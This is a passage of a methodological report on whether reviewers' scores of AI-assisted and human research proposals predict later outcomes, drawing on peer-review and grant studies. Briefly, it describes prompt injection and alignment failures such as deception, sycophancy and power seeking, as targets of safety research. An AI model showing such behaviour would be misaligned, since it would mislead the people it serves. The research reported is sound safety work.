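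When selection causes the gap, reviewers are right that the submitted works differ in quality, but it would be a mistake to conclude that one group usually has better ideas. To avoid this mistake, designers can record how many drafts each group discarded and have reviewers also score a random sample of unselected drafts from both. If the lead disappears in the random sample, selection explains it. An organization that plans to generate 40 proposals and use the best one may care more about the selected works, but it should count the hours people spend choosing.

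### What the form leaves out

A study can only find differences in the qualities it scores. Si and colleagues' form had no criterion for whether the method was sound, although the reviewers' comments described unsuitable datasets and missing steps. The physics form had no criterion for novelty, because all the plans started from a human researcher's idea.

A form that scores works one at a time cannot measure variety, so ten versions of one good idea can all score well. *IdeaTaste* measures variety as the share of each proposal's content that no similar proposal in its group contains. This share was 85% for 2026 papers on machine learning systems. For proposals by AI agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, it was 17% when the agents were given only the field, and 53% when each agent had its own topic and could look up the others' earlier proposals. A rating study could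 show reviewers a whole batch and ask how many different ideas it contains.

Criteria on the same form can favor different groups. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked 6,749 scientists to rate AI hypotheses about questions from their own papers. The scientists rated hypotheses closer to their own as more feasible, more likely to be true, and less novel. If one group's ideas are closer to a panel's own work, the panel will probably rate that group higher on feasibility and lower on novelty, even if the groups are equally good.

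The result also depends on what reviewers are asked. When scientists said how willing they were to adopt a hypothesis, its probability of being true counted more than twice as much as its novelty. In the 2024 experiment, the overall score closely followed novelty and excitement. The ideas that scientists are most willing to adopt could therefore differ from those that get the highest overall scores.

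Bao and colleagues also found that AI models hardly ever propose that something has no effect. Human researchers do so more than any of the models, but still not often. In safety research, learning that a popular technique does nothing can be very useful, yet a study testing this would get little credit on a form that scores excitement.

To check whether a rating form is missing a criterion, designers can compare AI-assisted and unassisted works that have the same scores on every criterion. If the unassisted works get overall scores 0.3 points higher, reviewers may value a quality that the form doesn't cover, or they may have guessed who wrote the works. The reviewers' comments may show which explanation is right.

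### Testing the scores against an outcome

All of these tests compare one set of ratings with another. With a later outcome that doesn't depend on the reviewers, a designer can check whether a given score means the same thing in both groups. The outcome could be the percentage of a project's claims that an outside team manages to reproduce. The designer then fits

outcome = a + b × s + c × g + d × (s × g) + error

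where s is the reviewers' score minus 3, and g is 1 for AI-assisted work and 0 for unassisted work. If the scores mean the same in both groups, c and d are both zero. A negative c means that AI-assisted works with a score of 3 turn out worse than unassisted works with the same score, so reviewers were too generous to them. A negative d means that the outcome rises less with each extra point for AI-assisted work.

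Suppose that a is 50, b is 10, c is −6 and d is −4:

| Reviewers' score | Expected outcome, unassisted | Expected outcome, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 38% |
| 3 | 50% | 44% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% |
| 5 | 70% | 56% |

An AI-assisted project with a 5 would do only as well as an unassisted project with a 3.6.

Noisy scores can make a fair rubric look biased. Suppose AI-assisted projects have outcomes 10 points higher because they really are better, and reviewers treat both groups fairly. With two reviewers per project, the reliability of the average score might be 0.51, as calculated earlier. The regression then attributes only 51% of the difference to the score and the other 49% to the group, so c is +4.9. Reviewers appear to have underrated AI-assisted work, when they were only imprecise. Using more reviewers per project reduces this error, and a designer who knows the reliability can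 correct for it.

The test also needs many projects. If outcomes typically differ from the prediction by 15 points, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.8, the test needs about 50 projects per group for a c of −6 to be twice its standard error, and about 180 per group for a d of −4. Few studies can follow that many projects to completion, though researchers later carried out some of the ideas from the 2024 experiment.

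### Clarity and breadth as real merits

Someone could object that much of this section treats good writing as a source of error in ratings. If AI helps researchers write more clearly, their work is better for readers, because clear text saves time and makes mistakes easier to find. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), an essay on research funding, acknowledges that AI can reduce the disadvantage of people who struggle with the language or with writing.

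The objection is a good reason to score clarity, but not to let clarity raise the score for soundness. The essay also warns that polish becomes a weaker sign of competence as it gets easier to produce, while evaluators keep rewarding it. Using the clarity score as s in the regression can test this. If clear proposals lead to better projects in the unassisted group but not in the AI-assisted group, d will be negative. In that case, readers would still benefit from the clear writing, but reviewers should stop treating it as evidence of a good plan.

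How much clarity should count depends on what the ratings are for. It deserves little weight when a funder is rating proposals, because the funder can ask for a confusing one to be rewritten. It matters more in a finished paper that hundreds of people will read. If a study aims to measure everything AI adds to research, rewriting all the texts in one style would remove some of what AI contributed. One solution is to have some reviewers score the original texts and others score the rewritten ones. Comparing scores for the originals includes AI's help with writing, while comparing scores for the rewritten texts comes closer to comparing the ideas.

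It is harder to give credit for breadth, because anyone can claim it. GPT-4.1 favored AI-assisted proposals most on broad applicability, while the human reviewers saw almost no overall difference between the groups. The anchors for breadth should therefore depend on what the researchers plan to test. A proposal could get a 2 if it presents a method for all language models but includes a test on only one, and a 4 if it includes tests on three very different models and explains where the method is likely to fail.

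## Whether ratings predict later value

A score has predictive validity if it forecasts a later, independent measure of the work's value. The five main candidates for that measure all have faults that matter in safety research.

| Later measure | What it records | Main fault for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Results on execution | Whether the idea works when a team tries it | The test usually stands in for a danger that nobody can safely produce. |
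| Replication | Whether other people get the same result | A trivial result can replicate perfectly, and a conceptual argument has nothing to rerun. |
| Adoption | Whether developers or researchers use the work | Companies may prefer a cheap method to a safe one, and often keep their methods private. |
| Citations | How often later papers refer to the work | They take years, follow fashion, and miss work that spreads through forums or inside companies. |
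| Retrospective expert judgment | What experts think of the work years later | The experts may share the first reviewers' mistakes, and they know which work became famous. |

None of these shows whether the work made AI systems less dangerous. If a safeguard prevents an accident, the accident never appears in anyone's data.

Results on execution are usually the most direct evidence. But *IdeaScientist* (2026) notes that execution is expensive and that its results reflect both the quality of an idea and the skill of the people who implement it. Results also depend on the choice of test. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that search for training methods to fix alignment failures. One group of agents tried to protect a small model from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that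 the model processes. The agents' score came from a single benchmark, on which their best method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −12% on a third, where the model got worse.

### Carrying out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the 2024 experiment, 24 written by AI and 19 by humans. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning who or what had written it. The random assignment kept researchers from choosing the most promising ideas.

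They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and submitted their code and a four-page paper. They could change details such as datasets and baselines but not the proposed method. Si and colleagues checked every change and stopped one project because the idea was too vague to carry out. Then 58 reviewers wrote 181 blinded reviews of the finished projects, using a form much like the earlier one.

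| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall score | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower on all four, but those differences could be due to chance when each idea is counted as one data point.

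Poor execution doesn't seem to be the reason. Reviewers thought both groups of projects followed the original ideas about equally well, and rated the code the same. The people with AI ideas did spend less time on them, 94 hours on average compared with 113.

A better explanation is that the first reviewers had rated what the ideas promised. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Another praised a plan to have native speakers judge a model's answers, but the researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money. Human evaluation was replaced like this in six of the AI ideas and none of the human ideas. Leaving those six out hardly changes the results. Reviewers of the finished projects also noticed missing baselines and high computing costs, which the first reviewers had rarely mentioned.

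Luck in the first ratings explains some of the fall in effectiveness scores. The AI ideas in this study had an average forecast of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all AI ideas in the 2024 experiment. The human ideas averaged 4.83, compared with 5.13 for all human ideas. New reviewers wouldn't repeat the same lucky and unlucky errors. But even if both groups had moved all the way back to their overall averages, the AI ideas would have lost only about 0.5 points and the human ideas would have gained 0.3. Together, these shifts are less than half of the 1.83-point difference between the two groups' changes in score. On novelty, both groups started close to their overall averages, so luck explains almost none of the change.

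Si and colleagues also checked whether the ideas with higher scores before execution were the ones with higher scores afterwards:

| Correlation between the scores before and after | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall score | −0.09 | 0.16 |

The later reviewers rated effectiveness after seeing measured results, so their scores are the closest thing to a real test of the earlier forecasts. On average, the forecasts for human ideas were almost exactly right, and those for AI ideas were 1.9 points too high. Within each group, the forecasts were very weak predictors of which ideas would work.

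The novelty scores are harder to interpret because the later score is just another panel's opinion. The AI ideas' lead on novelty disappeared when that panel looked more closely at the same ideas, but this doesn't show whether novel ideas turn out to be more valuable.

### How noise hides a relation

The correlations are also very imprecise. With about 20 ideas per group, the 95% interval around a correlation near zero extends by 0.4 or more in each direction. Noise in the scores also shrinks a correlation towards zero:

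observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the outcome)

Suppose reviewers' underlying judgment correlates at 0.5 with a project's value. Suppose also that a single reviewer's rating has a reliability of 0.34, the average for journal reviews, and that the outcome has a reliability of 0.6 because a second team might have got different results. The observed correlation between one reviewer's ratings and the outcomes would then be 0.5 × √(0.34 × 0.6), or about 0.23. A reader who didn't know about the noise might conclude that the reviewers had little skill.

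The first ratings in the execution study had this problem. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reanalyzes the ratings of 98 ideas from the 2024 experiment, most of which had only two or three reviews. It repeatedly splits each idea's reviews into two halves, and the novelty scores from the two halves correlate at 0.26 on average. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives a reliability of about 0.42 for the average of all an idea's reviews. With that reliability, a true correlation of 0.5 between novelty and a later outcome would appear as 0.32, even if the outcome were measured perfectly.

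The near-zero correlations are therefore weak evidence that the criteria are useless. The larger drop in the AI ideas' ratings is stronger evidence, because random noise tends to cancel out in a group average.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested narrower forecasts about which of two ideas for the same goal, such as two jailbreaking methods, would do better on most of the benchmarks. They took the ideas from conference papers and left the results out of the descriptions. Twenty-five researchers judged 45 pairs in their own areas, which included alignment, and five of them voted on each pair.

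The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (49%), no better than guessing. The margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the experts may have had a little skill. On average, an expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time. Five people guessing at random would agree with their majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward it. Wen and colleagues also report that mathematically complicated ideas that didn't work often misled the experts.

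An AI system built by Wen and colleagues did better. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search the literature. It was right on 29 of the 45 pairs (64%), and on 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Without the training, GPT-4.1 was close to chance. The system was also right on 64% of 33 pairs based on projects from the execution study, each comparing a new idea with its baseline.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, reached a similar accuracy with a much smaller model. They trained it on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, and it chose the better idea 77% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5 without such training. Both systems learned from ideas that were scored on benchmarks, so they may be of little help in judging a threat model or an open question about how AI systems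 behave.

These results suggest that expected effectiveness is a weak criterion when human reviewers score it. But the pairs came from published papers, which contain few hopeless ideas. Reviewers may be much better at recognizing a bad idea than at choosing between two decent ones.

### Conference scores and citations

In 2014, two independent committees reviewed the same 166 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They disagreed about 43 of them, and each committee would have rejected about half the papers the other accepted. The organizers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment and got about the same result, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

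Seven years after the 2014 conference, its program chairs looked up how often other papers had cited the submissions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report these correlations with citations, which they put on a logarithmic scale:

| Score | Papers | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, from 1 to 10 | Accepted | 0.05 |
| Potential for major impact, yes or no | Accepted | 0.16 |
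| Reviewer's confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 | Accepted | 0.25 |
| Quality, from 1 to 10 | Rejected | 0.22 |

The quality score largely decided which papers the conference accepted, but among accepted papers it correlated at only 0.05 with later influence. Correcting for noise in the scores barely changes this. The two committees' average quality scores correlated at 0.55, and dividing 0.05 by √0.55 gives only 0.07. The committees agreed less about impact, with a correlation of 0.27, so the same correction raises the impact score's correlation with later influence from 0.16 to about 0.3. To forecast influence, it is probably better to ask reviewers about influence than about quality.

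Reviewers' confidence scores predicted citations best, even though they weren't meant to describe the paper. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, and that such papers also attract more citations. However, a paper can be well cited without being correct.

### Why accepted work is misleading

Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Range restriction would produce some of this contrast even if reviewers were equally good at both. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, but the other things that affect citations, such as timing and luck, vary as much as they do among all submissions, so the scores explain less of the difference in citations between accepted papers.

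If r is the correlation among all submissions, and u is the standard deviation of scores among accepted papers divided by that among all papers, then

correlation among accepted papers = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Suppose a conference accepts the top quarter of papers by score, and scores are normally distributed. Then u, the standard deviation of scores among accepted papers divided by that among all submissions, is about 0.49. A correlation of 0.5 between score and later value among all submissions would fall to 0.27 among accepted papers.

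NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its submissions in 2014. If scores alone had decided this, a correlation of 0.30 between scores and later citations among all papers would fall to 0.22 among the rejected papers and 0.15 among the accepted ones, because each group covers a narrower range of scores. The observed correlations were 0.22 and 0.05, and the second has a standard error of about 0.05. The narrower range therefore explains part of the difference between the groups, but reviewers may also have been worse at ranking the stronger papers. The data on rejected papers are incomplete, because Cortes and Lawrence could trace only 680 of 1,264.

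Two studies of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) seem to contradict each other for a similar reason. Li and Agha's *Big names or big ideas* (2015) followed more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better review scores had better outcomes, even after the study adjusted for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations. Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* adds that for each 10 points worse a grant scored, it was 19% less likely to lead to a high-impact publication and 14% less likely to lead to a patent.

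Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed only the 102,740 grants from the same data with scores in the best 20 percentiles, since the agency now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If the agency could fund only half of these grants, a grant that later ranked in the top half by citations would have a 58% chance of being funded by score, compared with 50% by lottery.

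Range restriction is only part of the explanation, because scores can track real differences in averages and still forecast individual grants very poorly. In the restricted data, a score 10 points worse went with about 96 fewer citations, a large difference given that the median grant had about 128. But a typical forecast for one grant was wrong by about 600 citations, because a few grants produce extremely influential papers. The scores would therefore help a funder choosing thousands of grants, but they would be little better than guessing for a reviewer choosing between two good applications.

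Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% and let a lottery choose among them. A lottery would also help researchers study the scores, because it would fund some projects regardless of their exact rank.

### Safety research

The August 2026 comparison of AI agents with experienced researchers could have shown how well ratings predict which safety ideas succeed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the alignment failures in the study. The researchers had up to eight hours to describe a training method that would reduce a failure such as deception or sycophancy.

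The team then implemented each idea, trained the model three times, and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the idea closed on several safety benchmarks. An idea scored zero if any benchmark failed to improve or if the model's general abilities got significantly worse. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers had chosen, in 6.4 hours on average.

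The agents had large advantages because they saw their scores and tried roughly 150 methods per failure. Each researcher submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The result is therefore better evidence of what repeated testing can achieve than of who has better first ideas.

It provides even less evidence about ratings. A second expert checked each idea for technical soundness, clarity, completeness and use of earlier research, but the only possible outcomes were approval, correction or rejection. All 30 ideas passed, so the check can't show whether better-rated ideas did better. The same experts could have scored the ideas from 1 to 5 on a few criteria in a few extra minutes.

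AI judges rated the novelty of the ideas. In an experiment on two failures, power seeking and sycophancy, new groups of agents could train a model only with methods that a judge considered surprising enough. These agents matched or beat the unrestricted agents on the benchmarks. But in conversations where another AI model tried to provoke bad behavior, the more novel method was much safer for power seeking and worse for sycophancy. These opposite results don't support using novelty to predict success.

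In the same study, more complex methods had higher scores overall, but mainly because the agents' methods became both more complex and more effective as the search went on. Among methods from the same stage, the correlation weakened or reversed. A criterion for rating human projects could seem to predict success for a similar reason if, for example, better-funded teams both wrote more detailed proposals and got better results.

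#### Learning taste from citations

Researchers often use the word "taste" for the ability to recognize promising work early. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained AI models to predict which of two papers would get more citations. They made 720,341 pairs of papers matched by field and date. Their best model chose correctly 83% of the time, both on papers from the training period and on papers from the following year. Without this training, GPT-5.4 scored 82% on the papers from the training period.

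This is much easier than reviewing proposals. The models read titles and abstracts, and abstracts usually include the experiments' results. The pairs also leave out close calls, because one paper in each pair has significantly more citations than the other.

The same model also chose the paper with the better review scores in 88% of pairs from another conference. Tong and colleagues think this suggests the model learned something general about what researchers value. That may be true, but the result also means that citations aren't a fully independent check on reviewers. If a fashionable topic raises both a paper's review scores and its citations, reviewers will seem to have predicted the paper's value.

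Another problem is that citations can come late. Tong and colleagues note that some influential papers get few at first. Measuring how quickly a new paper collects citations allows an earlier assessment, but it favors methods that others can use immediately. A more efficient training technique will usually score higher on this measure than a careful argument that a popular safety test is misleading.

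#### Sparse autoencoders

Expert opinion of sparse autoencoders changed within two years. Many interpretability teams adopted the method after Bricken and colleagues' favorable ratings in 2023. In 2025, results from Heap and colleagues' random networks and Mueller and colleagues' benchmark raised doubts about it. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and made research on the method a lower priority.

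A reviewer in 2023 could have correctly scored the features highly for being understandable but wrongly expected them to be the best tool for practical tasks. Opinion has since changed, and may change again. People remember this case because of that change, and nobody has a set of scores from 2023 to check, so it isn't evidence of how often reviewers are wrong.

#### Judging past grants

Experts also disagree about the value of work funded years earlier. In 2022, Nuño Sempere asked six researchers to estimate the relative value of the nine largest AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy, a major funder, made in 2018. Their estimates differed widely.

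When judges disagree that much, a study needs several of them. Suppose one retrospective judge has a reliability of 0.2. If a study used one reviewer beforehand and one judge afterwards, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.13. Averaging the ratings of six independent judges would raise the reliability of the outcome measure to 0.6 and the observed correlation to 0.23.

### A study that would measure predictive validity

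Each criterion is a forecast of something different, so each needs its own outcome. For proposals, the pairs could look like this:

| Score given beforehand | Outcome to compare it with |
|---|---|
| Novelty | How similar the closest earlier work is, after two people have each spent a day searching for it |
| Feasibility | Whether the team finishes the plan within its time and budget |
| Importance | Among projects that succeed, whether the intended users change what they do |
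| Expected effectiveness | Whether the method reaches the proposal's own target on a test that the team hasn't seen |
| Soundness of method | Whether experts who see the full results agree that the experiment answered its question, even if the answer was no |
| Overall score | The average value that six new experts give the project two years later, without seeing the first scores |

The designers should randomly select which proposals to carry out, so that weak ones are included. A funder that can't afford this could still fund a few low-scoring proposals by lottery. If low-scoring proposals are less likely to be selected, the analysis should give more weight to those that are, to compensate.

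The teams shouldn't see the scores, because they might work harder on a proposal that experts liked. Giving some proposals to two teams would show how much the outcome depends on the team.

A study like this should spend more of its budget on reviews than a comparison of two groups would. If a criterion's true correlation with the outcome is 0.5 and the outcome has a reliability of 0.6, the study would need about 150 finished projects with one reviewer per proposal, or about 76 with four, for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Three extra reviews for each of the 76 projects would take 228 hours at an hour each, while 75 extra projects would take about 7,700 hours at the pace of Si and colleagues' researchers.

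AI agents could make it cheaper to carry out research ideas. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), ten people rated AI-generated research ideas, and the same automated system tried to turn each idea into a short empirical study. An AI judge then compared the studies. Using one system for every idea removes differences in skill between teams but favors ideas that suit the system, so human teams should carry out a random sample of the same ideas. Such a comparison would also need more than the study's ten ideas per source.

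Ratings of interpretability findings need to be checked against a different outcome, such as whether an outside team gets the same result on a second model. For conceptual writeups, a new panel could look for the strongest published objection two years later and rate its strength and centrality. That would test whether the first reviewers had noticed the weak point.

A correlation with later results isn't enough to test scores for expected effectiveness, because it wouldn't reveal the inflated forecasts for AI ideas. Reviewers should give this score as the percentage chance that a proposal will reach its target. About 70% of the proposals given a 70% chance should then do so, in both the AI-assisted and unassisted groups.

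The designers should also check how well each score predicts the other criteria's outcomes. For example, novelty scores should predict the results of the literature search better than they predict whether the team finishes on time. If every score predicts every outcome equally well, the reviewers probably formed one general impression, and the separate criteria add little to the overall score.
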